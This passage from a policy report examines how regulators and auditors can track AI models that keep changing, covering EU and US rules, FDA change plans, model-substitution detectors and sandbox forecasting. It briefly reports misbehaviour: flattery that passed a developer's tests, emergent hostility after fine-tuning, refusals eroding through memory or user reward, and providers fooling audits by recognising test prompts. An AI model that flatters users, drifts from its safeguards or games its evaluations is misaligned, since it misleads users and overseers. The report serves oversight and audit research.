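Cursor's duties might go beyond documentation. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens, which suggests about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If Cursor added three times as much computation, the total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Kimi itself would be below that threshold. This is a rough estimate based on a brief public remark, and Cursor could try to rebut the presumption.

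Once Cursor is the provider, its later changes are part of its own model's lifecycle. Even if it ran its five-hour training loop on Composer 2 for ten years, the Commission would still regard the result as the same model. The one-third rule would apply to Cursor's work before release but not to the training loop that continues afterwards.

### Comparing behaviour instead

A regulator could instead compare how the model behaves before and after a change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes two ways to measure this difference directly.

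There are two ways to judge whether a changed model counts as a new one. One is to compare capability profiles, which show how well each version does at different kinds of task. GPT-4's profile, for example, changed considerably between March and June 2023. The other is to compare individual answers. This can reveal changes that an overall score hides, because two versions can both score 80% while making mistakes on different questions.

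Some agreement between versions happens by chance, so a tester has to correct for it. If two versions each answer 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. They will therefore agree on 68%. If a tester finds that they actually agree on 95%, the corrected agreement is

(0.95 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.84,

where 1 means that both versions get exactly the same questions right and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The study discusses a more refined measure of this kind, called CAPA, which also uses the probabilities that the models give to each possible answer.

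Direct comparison would catch a small fine-tuning run with large effects, which the one-third rule misses. It also would not flag changes that only make a model run faster. But it is expensive, and it detects only differences that the chosen questions reveal. A comparison based on mathematics and coding would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery, as OpenAI's own tests did.

As a substitute that needs fewer resources, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using the fine-tuning method, the compute and the amount of data to predict how much a model's behaviour will change. Researchers would first have to run experiments to test how well these predictions match actual changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a threshold for either approach. They find no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and leave the choice to policymakers.

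### When a provider must update its risk report

For the most advanced models, the EU's code of practice partly avoids the problem. It ties new assessments to changes in risk, whether or not the model counts as new. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

A company that signs the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must carry out a full risk assessment before release and again whenever certain conditions in Measure 7.6 are met, but it can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

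Under Measure 7.6, the company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. One possible ground is a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or what it has access to, whether through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. A new tool can require an update even if the model's weights stay the same. Other possible grounds are a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were inaccurate.

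The company normally has a reasonable time to update the report after it learns of the problem. But if a deliberate change to the model caused the problem, the company must finish both the assessment and the updated report before it releases the change.

The word "deliberate" is hard to apply to a model that learns from use. Suppose CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, adjusts its weights after every conversation. Its maker chose to switch learning on but did not choose what CodeBot would learn. If only chosen changes are deliberate, the maker can let CodeBot keep learning and wait to update the report until the maker discovers a problem. Because the deadline starts only when the maker becomes aware of a problem, the maker has little reason to look for one and might never find it.

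Another reading treats switching on learning as the deliberate change. The maker would then have to assess how CodeBot might develop before switching learning on. This reading fits the code better, since one of its recitals calls for signatories to interpret the measures in light of their aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But it would still require only one assessment at the start, which could become outdated as CodeBot learned.

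Each release in Cursor's loop, by contrast, looks deliberate, because the company decides on it after testing. If Measure 7.6 applied to Composer, Cursor would still not need a full assessment every five hours, because a single small update would rarely undermine the case for accepting the risks. But hundreds of updates together might undermine that case without any one of them requiring a new report.

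A separate deadline helps with this. A company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each model that is among its most capable on the market. It need not do so if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least about as safe as one whose risks the company has already assessed. A company that changes its model's weights every five hours would make about 876 updates in six months, so it could hardly claim the first exemption. The deadline would not cover a learning model that was no longer among the company's most capable, even if millions of people still used it.

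The code also requires lighter, often automated tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Companies choose these points based on factors such as time, compute or user access. A company that updates its model every five hours could run a fixed set of safety tests after every 100 updates, or about every three weeks. The European Commission's text allows this schedule but does not require any particular interval.

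### American laws and company policies

California's SB 53 uses a vaguer test, but applies it to the developer's own changes. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires the largest developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough for a new report. Each company can therefore set its own criteria, though outsiders can read them and compare them with what the company does.

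The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year, taking account of changes in their models' capabilities, but had no separate rule for substantially modified versions. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's law and added a duty to publish a report for a new or substantially modified model. Illinois also uses the phrase "substantially modified."

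These state laws cover a case that the EU's one-third rule excludes, in which a developer heavily retrains its own model after release. The Commission still regards the result as the same model, while California may require a new transparency report. But the state laws assume that there is a distinct "version" to report on. If a model changes a little after every conversation, the developer may not release a substantially modified version on any particular day.

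Companies' own policies show how they might decide when a changed model counts as new. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for new assessments when a significant change in how the company offered a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, made the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable. It also covered small updates that produced an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but OpenAI could identify such an increase only by testing the update or noticing its effects in use. The framework concentrated on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so GPT-4o's shift toward flattering users would not have met either condition.

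The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two triggers for a comprehensive assessment. The first was a model notably more capable than the last one given such an assessment, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also reflects improvements in training methods. The second was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in getting the most out of a model. The second trigger suits a continually changing model much better because it counts small changes together, so no one has to decide which ones were important. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this scheme with one that includes risk reports every three to six months. A model on Cursor's schedule could go through more than 400 updates between reports issued three months apart.

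## Can future changes be approved in advance?

Under the rules described so far, someone has to decide whether each change to a product requires a new assessment. A regulator could instead assess planned changes before the product goes on sale, then let the company make them without asking again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system of this kind. It covers medical devices, which under US law include software that helps diagnose disease.

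### The American change plan

In 2019, FDA proposed approving future changes to devices in advance, and Congress gave the idea a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Normally, a manufacturer needs new permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act removes that requirement for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan" FDA has already authorised. FDA issued guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

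A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, and it specifies the scores a new version must reach. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests will control the risks.

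FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination, with the help of a drug that makes them visible. The plan for future changes lets the manufacturer retrain the model to work faster, provided that accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer can therefore release a retrained version that is 20% faster and just as accurate. It must apply to FDA again to use a different dose of the drug, because the plan does not mention doses.

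Plans are optional, but a manufacturer that has one must follow it. A significant change outside the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. The guidance also covers "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically. For such devices, FDA officials suggest limits on how far the updates may go. They also advise manufacturers to list only a few specific changes, all of which must keep the device within its intended use.

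### One device and its first update

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses CT scans of people with suspected lung scarring. It looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a serious form of scarring with no known cause, and reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". FDA authorised the software in 2024 and its change plan on 7 November 2025, according to the agency's device database (FDA (2025)).

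The plan allows Imvaria to alter the model's architecture, add training data, or add inputs such as the patient's age, sex and breathing tests, as long as the software still uses the scan. According to the clearance summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Fibresolve (with PCCP)* (2025), the main risk of each change is lower accuracy or poorer results on new kinds of patient. To control this risk, Imvaria must run every new version on a test dataset and show that it is not meaningfully worse than the previous one.

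Imvaria has since used the plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2, which adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and how much air they can forcibly breathe out. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1. The researchers, who include Imvaria's chief executive, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF.

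Sensitivity is the share of patients with IPF that the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without IPF that it leaves unflagged. The tests compared sensitivity with a threshold of 30% and specificity with a threshold of 80%. The protocol also required that version 2 be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. To allow for chance, the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference (new score minus old) had to be above −10.

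| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

For all 300 patients, the interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, and for the change in specificity from −0.5 to +3.7. Version 2 passed easily because the plan requires only that an update does not make the software much worse. It found three more patients with IPF and raised three fewer false alarms, but this improvement could be due to chance.

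The plan also carries over weaknesses from the original approval. Imvaria's first study compared the software's sensitivity with that of an expert panel, which used strict criteria and rarely diagnosed IPF, but compared its specificity with a fixed target of 80%. FDA objected in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* that this choice favoured the software in both comparisons. It still authorised Fibresolve because it saw a "small probable benefit" in a disease that is hard to diagnose. The change plan nevertheless calls for statistical tests in line with the original ones. On thin-slice scans, the only kind for which FDA authorised the software, the lower bound of the confidence interval for version 2's specificity is 76%, below the 80% target.

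Testing on the same 300 patients makes it easy to compare two versions, but a company that tries many versions on them will eventually find one that does well by luck. The patients' scans also date from 2005 to 2018. FDA warned that the results might not hold for modern scanners and required Imvaria to study the software's performance on newer images after release.

As with Cursor's frequent updates, quality can decline in small steps if the only limit is on how much worse each version can be than the previous one. Four updates that each lowered sensitivity by 3 points would take it from 41% to 29%. A floor of 30% would stop the fourth. FDA officials also advise manufacturers to compare every version with the unmodified device. In simulations published in 2021, the statisticians Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon found that simple automatic approval rules regularly led to this kind of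 decline. Rules that limited the total number of bad approvals largely prevented it without blocking many good updates, but the simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same.

### Few plans, and no sign of devices that learn in use

Most manufacturers have not asked for a plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 (5.4%) had one. For 72% of these plans, the public record covered all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). For the other 28%, a hospital could not learn from the public record everything it might need to know about future changes to its software.

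*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 new devices (16.7%) had a plan. The two studies evidently count different devices, and perhaps use different definitions of a plan. Even by the higher figure, five out of six new devices had no plan.

No authorised device is known to learn continuously while in use. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that all the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time, and there is no sign of an exception since. Fibresolve fits this pattern because Imvaria built and tested version 2 as a finished product. American experience therefore shows that a regulator can approve planned updates in advance, but it has not yet shown whether a regulator can safely approve a device that updates itself.

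### Locked or adaptive?

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen criticised the preference for locked algorithms. They argued that locking an algorithm gives up much of the benefit of machine learning, which comes from continuing to adapt. Locking also does not keep a device's performance constant, because patients, equipment and medical practice change. They wanted regulators to focus on continuous monitoring and rely less on written plans for future changes.

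Fibresolve illustrates two of these risks. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a hospital buys scanners that produce sharper images than those in the training data. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. In 2022, for example, doctors revised the international guidelines for diagnosing IPF to accept a wider range of scan patterns as sufficient without a biopsy. A locked model trained on older diagnoses would not reflect the revision, even if it had done well in its original tests.

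Babic and colleagues also wanted regulators to check that an algorithm treats similar patients similarly. This can be harder when the algorithm keeps learning while in use. If it changes on Tuesday night, two patients with nearly identical scans could get different answers on Tuesday and Wednesday.

Continuous monitoring also requires knowing the correct answers, which in medicine can take a long time to arrive. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues note that the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis among Fibresolve's test patients was 213 days. If the software adjusted itself every day, it would go through about 200 versions before doctors knew whether the first had been right about a typical patient. The delay matters less with a locked model, because the late results still apply to the version in use.

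The diagnoses treated as correct answers may also depend on the software, because doctors consider Fibresolve's output when they agree on a diagnosis. If a wrong output persuades them, the patient's record will appear to confirm it, and training a model on such records would reinforce the mistake.

These difficulties justify setting limits before a model starts to learn, but not relying on those limits alone. FDA has moved some way towards the critics by combining advance limits with monitoring. Besides the study it required for Fibresolve, it issued draft guidance in 2025 that discusses monitoring plans to detect shifts in data once a device is in use, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. Babic and colleagues hoped monitoring could largely replace advance plans, but this remains untested while manufacturers sell only locked devices.

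### The European exception

The EU AI Act also provides a form of advance approval. Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the original conformity assessment must have covered the changes. Without this exception, a recruitment tool that learned from recruiters' choices might need a new assessment whenever what it learned affected its compliance.

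The text does not explain how a provider can determine in advance what a system will learn from future users. The most workable reading is that the provider sets limits on the change in advance but does not have to specify its content. CERRE similarly holds that learning from users can fall under the exception if the results stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. A vendor could therefore not exempt every later change by writing that its tool "will improve with use".

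The European exception differs from the American plan mainly in who approves it. The FDA reviews every change listed in a plan. The vendor of a European recruitment tool carries out its own conformity assessment, so it would also approve its own plan for the tool's learning. The Act does not prescribe margins, floors or a comparison with the original version, so a vendor could adopt all three or set limits so wide that no update would ever breach them.

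For medical devices above the lowest risk class, an independent body does take part in the assessment. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed adding change plans to the EU's device law, and legislators were still negotiating the proposal in August 2026. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome it in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*. One of them works for Philips, which makes such devices. They say the cost of reassessment currently leads many manufacturers to sell static models. But they expect the plans to help only with changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. For example, a diagnostic agent that searches a medical database may give different advice after someone adds new studies, even though its manufacturer has changed nothing.

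### When a better score makes other systems worse

A change can stay within an approved plan and still cause harm in other products. In CERRE's earlier example, the hospital risk score (System A) and ward alarm (System C) belong to a chain of four high-risk systems from different vendors. System B also uses the risk score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and System D relies partly on System C's predictions to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

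System A's recalibration makes its scores more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this update in a change plan, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C may now receive scores outside the range in which their vendors validated the two systems.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose System A used to classify 700 of every 1,000 patients as low-risk, and 2% of those 700 got seriously worse after surgery. System C's vendor set a loose alarm threshold for this group to spare nurses false alarms. System A had overestimated the risk of another 100 elderly patients and put them in the high-risk class. After the update, it correctly gives them a risk of 8%, which is below its cut-off of 10%, so they join the low-risk group. The share of that group who get worse is now

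(700 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.08) / 800 = 2.75%.

This is more than a third higher than the rate for which the vendor chose the threshold. The 100 elderly patients have also lost the tighter monitoring they received under the old, less accurate score. System B may suggest less cautious doses for them, and System D may plan for too few intensive-care beds if System C misses early signs of trouble.

Testing System A alone would show only an improvement. FDA officials ask manufacturers to consider how a change affects a device's other functions, but this covers only one company's device, not everything a hospital connects to it. In 2020, Gerke, Babic, Evgeniou and Cohen argued that, for reasons like this, regulators should assess the wider system in which medical AI works, including the people who use it. But no two hospitals have the same combination of software, so a regulator could not test them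 all.

As an easier precaution, System A's vendor could announce each update in advance and supply both old and new scores for a few weeks. The hospital could then see which patients would be classified differently and ask System C's vendor to adjust the threshold before the switch. The notice has to reach someone who knows that System C depends on the score. The hospital should know this, though System A's vendor may not.

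### What a general assistant lacks

A change plan needs a stated purpose, a measurable result and a limited set of changes. Fibresolve meets these requirements because it looks for one disease, its answers can be compared with final diagnoses, and its plan names three kinds of change. It has only two possible answers, so a bad update can at worst give more patients the wrong answer.

A general-purpose assistant has no stated purpose in this sense, and usually no assessed version to compare a changed one with, so Article 43(4) can't be applied to it. A developer could write a purpose such as "helping users with lawful tasks", but that would rule out almost no updates.

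A developer can measure how well an assistant answers mathematics or medical questions, but no single score covers everything people use it for. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 improved on some tasks and got worse on others, so a plan approved in advance could have allowed or ruled out the update depending on which tasks it listed. A later update that made GPT-4o flatter users passed the tests OpenAI had chosen, because none of them measured flattery.

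The developer can limit how it trains the model, for instance by fixing the kind of training data and the number of training steps, but it is much harder to limit how that training changes the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile in conversations that had nothing to do with code. A plan that allowed "further training on programming examples" would have described the change accurately without revealing the danger.

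### Plans for a single behaviour

A narrower plan could set limits on one measurable behaviour of an assistant. Suppose the original version refuses 98% of a certain kind of harmful request. The plan might allow automatic updates as long as the rate stays within one percentage point of the original. With a 5% risk of passing a version that has fallen by a full point, and an 80% chance of passing one that has not changed, the number of test requests needed for each version is roughly

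*n* = 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.01² ≈ 2,400.

A developer can easily automate 2,400 requests. But it would need about 270,000 to get the same assurance for each combination of the 16 policy areas and seven languages in Anthropic's tests of Claude. That might be acceptable for a release every few months but expensive for an update every five hours. Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. If all 144 updates in a month were a full point worse, about seven would pass.

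A minimum refusal rate for malicious requests would have caught some of the failures described earlier. For example, even a small test would have detected the drop when a coding agent's memory of its own work nearly halved its refusals of such requests. The plan would also need a maximum refusal rate for harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. Pictures and speech would need their own limits because refusals learned in text transfer to them unevenly.

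Such a plan could not approve the assistant as a whole. It would not have stopped GPT-4o's flattery or the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because neither was a failure to refuse a harmful request. The plan should let the developer keep updating the system, but require it to stop when a listed behaviour crosses its limit. Regulators would still need other ways to find problems that nobody had listed.

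Full change plans are more promising for products with one purpose, even if they run on a general-purpose model. The vendor of the recruitment tool discussed earlier could plan to retrain it every year and require that the shortlisting rate for women stay at or above 80% of the rate for men. If the retrained tool shortlists 36 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio is 90% and the tool passes. If it shortlists only 26 of the women, the ratio is 65% and the vendor would have to withdraw the update. The plan would also need a measure of accuracy, because a tool can shortlist women and men at equal rates and still choose poorly.

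However, the vendor does not control the underlying model. If the supplier replaced it, the tests behind the plan would no longer apply to the product. The plan should therefore name the exact model version, require new tests when the supplier changes it, and have the vendor regularly run a few standard test applications to detect an unannounced switch.

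## How can a system that keeps changing be audited?

A vendor that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model needs to notice if the supplier replaces that model. So do hospitals, researchers and regulators who rely on earlier tests of a service. The supplier can compare its own files, but outsiders usually see only the model's answers and have to work out from them whether it has changed.

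### Fixed names and repeated questions

Many companies sell access to dated versions of their models. Customers who ask for the version of August 2024 expect to get the same one a year later, and sometimes they do. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detected no change in OpenAI's GPT-4o of 6 August 2024 between June and December 2025. But when they asked Lambda and Nebius, which host other developers' models, about suspected changes, both declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly.

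Even the provider may not know that its system has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure faults in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The simplest check is to put the same benchmark questions to a service every day and track the score, but this is expensive for volunteers. One project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

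### Do two sets of answers share a source?

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a test that does not require knowing the correct answers. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service being audited, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

The test compares answers position by position and counts how often they have the same token in the same place. Let *s*<sub>PP</sub> be the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, *s*<sub>QQ</sub> the average for two answers from the service, and *s*<sub>PQ</sub> the average for one of each. The distance between the two sources is then

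*D* = *s*<sub>PP</sub> + *s*<sub>QQ</sub> − 2*s*<sub>PQ</sub>.

Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 of 50 positions on average, but a pair with one answer from each source matches in 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see how often chance would produce a *D* of at least 6, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recalculates *D*, a thousand times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles reach 6, the auditor concludes that the sources differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

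In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. Gao and colleagues also tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. When a model had been fine-tuned on program code, the test could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, so an auditor does not need to know in advance what subject a change involves.

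### Cheaper detectors

Later methods get more information from each request. Chauvin and colleagues send a service the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server handles other people's requests at the same time, so the researchers average them and test whether the averages have changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.92 at distinguishing altered models from originals, compared with 0.67 for model equality testing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

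The researchers checked 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single company, every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no confirmation of what happened in any of these cases. The method works only if the service supplies log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

Their 2026 method needs only the model's output text. It uses prompts for which the model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens. With the randomness setting at zero, a model normally gives the same token every time, but in a near-tie, tiny rounding differences can tip the choice either way. A small change in the weights breaks the tie, so the model gives the same token each time. Suppose an auditor asks each of five such prompts three times. If the two tokens are still equally likely, all three answers to one prompt will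 agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. The chance of this for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, so five unanimous sets of answers are strong evidence of a change.

Chauvin and colleagues used this method on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice by the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

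Another method checks whether a service is running the model it advertises by asking it to pick numbers at random. Models tend to favour certain numbers, and the favourites differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, put five questions of this kind to a service 50 times each. For the four models they studied most closely, the test correctly distinguished the advertised model from 15 possible substitutes more than 99.5% of the time.

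An agent may return only a command to a tool. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore give a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record which it chooses. The test detected the difference in all 630 pairings of different models. When the researchers added a system prompt to an unchanged model, the test raised a false alarm in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for model equality testing.

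Whether the lower figure is better depends on the purpose of the audit. A customer who suspects a reseller of substituting a cheaper model doesn't want an alarm every time someone rewords the instructions. But a bad system prompt was enough to make Grok raise "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and a test that doesn't detect changes to the instructions could easily have missed the problem. An auditor who cares about behaviour should run both kinds of test.

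| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers (Gao and colleagues) | Answers of about 50 tokens | Under $1 per audit | Added instructions can look like a new model |
| Log-probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | Probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Most services do not supply them |
| Near-ties (Chauvin and colleagues) | One word of output | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | About a quarter of endpoints yielded no suitable prompt |
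| Forced choices (Miao and colleagues) | 250 short answers | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Changed settings can cause alarms |
| Tool choices (Wang and colleagues) | 1,000 tool calls | Not directly comparable | Mostly misses added instructions |

A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the original model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to resold services, warns that a pass does not certify that the service is faithful, because the test covers only the samples it used.

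These detectors suit a system that is supposed to stay the same. If CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, adjusts its weights every five hours, a sensitive detector will report a change every five hours. The auditor already knows that CodeBot is changing and needs to find out how much and in what way.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose CodeBot refused 98% of a certain class of harmful requests when it went on sale, and an auditor wants to notice if the rate falls to 96%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

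*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the probability of detection. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the two refusal rates vary by chance.

Testing this often produces too many false alarms. A test every five hours means 1,752 tests a year, and 5% of them, about 88, will raise an alarm even if CodeBot never changes. After a few months, the staff would probably stop investigating. The auditor could set a stricter threshold that allows an average of one false alarm a year, but this raises the number of prompts needed to about 2,700 per version.

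A slow decline, like the one imagined earlier for Cursor's updates, is harder to catch. If every update lowers the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points, the auditor would need about 31 million prompts per version to detect the difference between one version and the next. After 200 updates, or about six weeks, the rate has fallen by two percentage points. By comparing the latest version with a fixed baseline, the original CodeBot, the auditor would then have an 80% chance of detecting the decline with only 1,140 prompts. Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful for identifying which update caused a sudden failure.

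Statisticians call this kind of monitoring change-point detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an alarm that sounds sooner also sounds falsely more often. In some tests designed for constant checking, the auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and, with each new result, bets that the system has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however often the auditor looks. Sounding the alarm at $20 therefore limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% for the whole monitoring period, instead of 5% for every test.

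Li (2026) found in *Who Drifted* that an ordinary test, repeated after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

Li also points out that the baseline itself can be unreliable, because companies often use another AI model to grade answers and that model's supplier may change it too. If the refusal score falls, either CodeBot has become worse or the grader has become stricter. Li suggests keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and having the AI grader mark them again at regular intervals. CodeBot's learning cannot affect these answers, so if their marks change, the grader has changed.

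In one trial, Li replaced a grader based on Gemini 3.1 Pro with one based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the grader stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another. The fixed answers must be graded often enough to reveal a changed grader before its new marks trigger a false alarm about the product.

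### Simulating months of use

All these tests find a problem only after it has appeared. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study, before release, how a system might develop, and then to forecast how each copy's capabilities and tendencies will change. They call the path of these changes a behavioural trajectory.

The first tool is a sandbox, a closed environment in which many copies of the system go through long periods of simulated use. Evaluators can write the inputs themselves, let simulated users react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. The feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off, run ordinary tests, then switch it back on. The results show how each copy changes over time.

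The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a case in which a coding assistant, CodeBot, refuses to write code that exploits a security flaw, and the user protests that they are a professional testing their own company's systems. Many such users are telling the truth and are pleased when CodeBot gives in. If CodeBot learns from their satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. In a sandbox, evaluators could simulate thousands of these conversations and measure how fast refusals decline.

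Suppose auditors run 1,000 copies of a system through six simulated months and none becomes dangerous. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because at that rate, 1,000 copies would include no dangerous ones about one time in 20. If a million people each had their own copy, 3,000 might have a dangerous one. This estimate also assumes that the simulated users resemble the real ones.

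The second tool is a predictive monitor. Each sandbox run provides examples of a system's state, the interactions that followed, and its later test results. Evaluators can train a separate model on these examples to predict how a real copy will behave after, say, its next hundred sessions, and to estimate how certain that prediction is. The company could then pause the copy's learning before it reached a dangerous state. Researchers have already built a simple monitor for learning within a single conversation, but forecasts over months of stored memories or changing weights are still only a proposal.

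### Why the forecasts may fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles, both familiar from the mathematics of systems that change over time. One is extreme sensitivity to small differences, which makes long-range weather forecasts fail. If a small difference between two copies of CodeBot doubled every ten sessions, a difference of one part in a million would grow about a millionfold in 200 sessions, and the copies would have little in common. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 100 sessions.

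The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors. Suppose CodeBot keeps notes and consults the ones most like its current task. If its early notes recommend careful testing, it will tend to write more notes like them. If they recommend quick fixes, it will tend to write more of those instead. Every sandbox run might end in careful testing only because none began with notes recommending quick fixes. An attacker could push a copy towards the bad end state, and the copy would stay there after the attack ended.

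Evaluators can demonstrate either problem with very few runs, but no number of good runs can rule it out. No one has yet shown that either problem prevents useful forecasts for current AI systems. One agent deteriorated suddenly in tests by Shao and colleagues, which suggests that sudden changes at least deserve attention.

Developers could make their systems easier to forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that make nearby states converge, limits on how much experience a system can accumulate, and circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when its path becomes unpredictable. They acknowledge that companies would adopt these measures voluntarily, and they leave regulation to future work.

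They also address the objection that no general-purpose system that learns could avoid both obstacles. They reply that only experiments can settle this, and that evaluators should begin with today's systems, which already learn within conversations and from stored notes. That is a good reason to do the research, but a regulator who has to approve a product next year cannot rely on its results.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also dispute the objection that output filters are enough. They say filters will still catch plainly harmful text but may miss new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late. They also dispute the claim that current red-teaming already explores what a model could become, because red-teaming leaves out information about how people will actually use the system. Other critics point out that users already build agents no developer could test in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues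 agree, and see this as another reason to study how agents develop.

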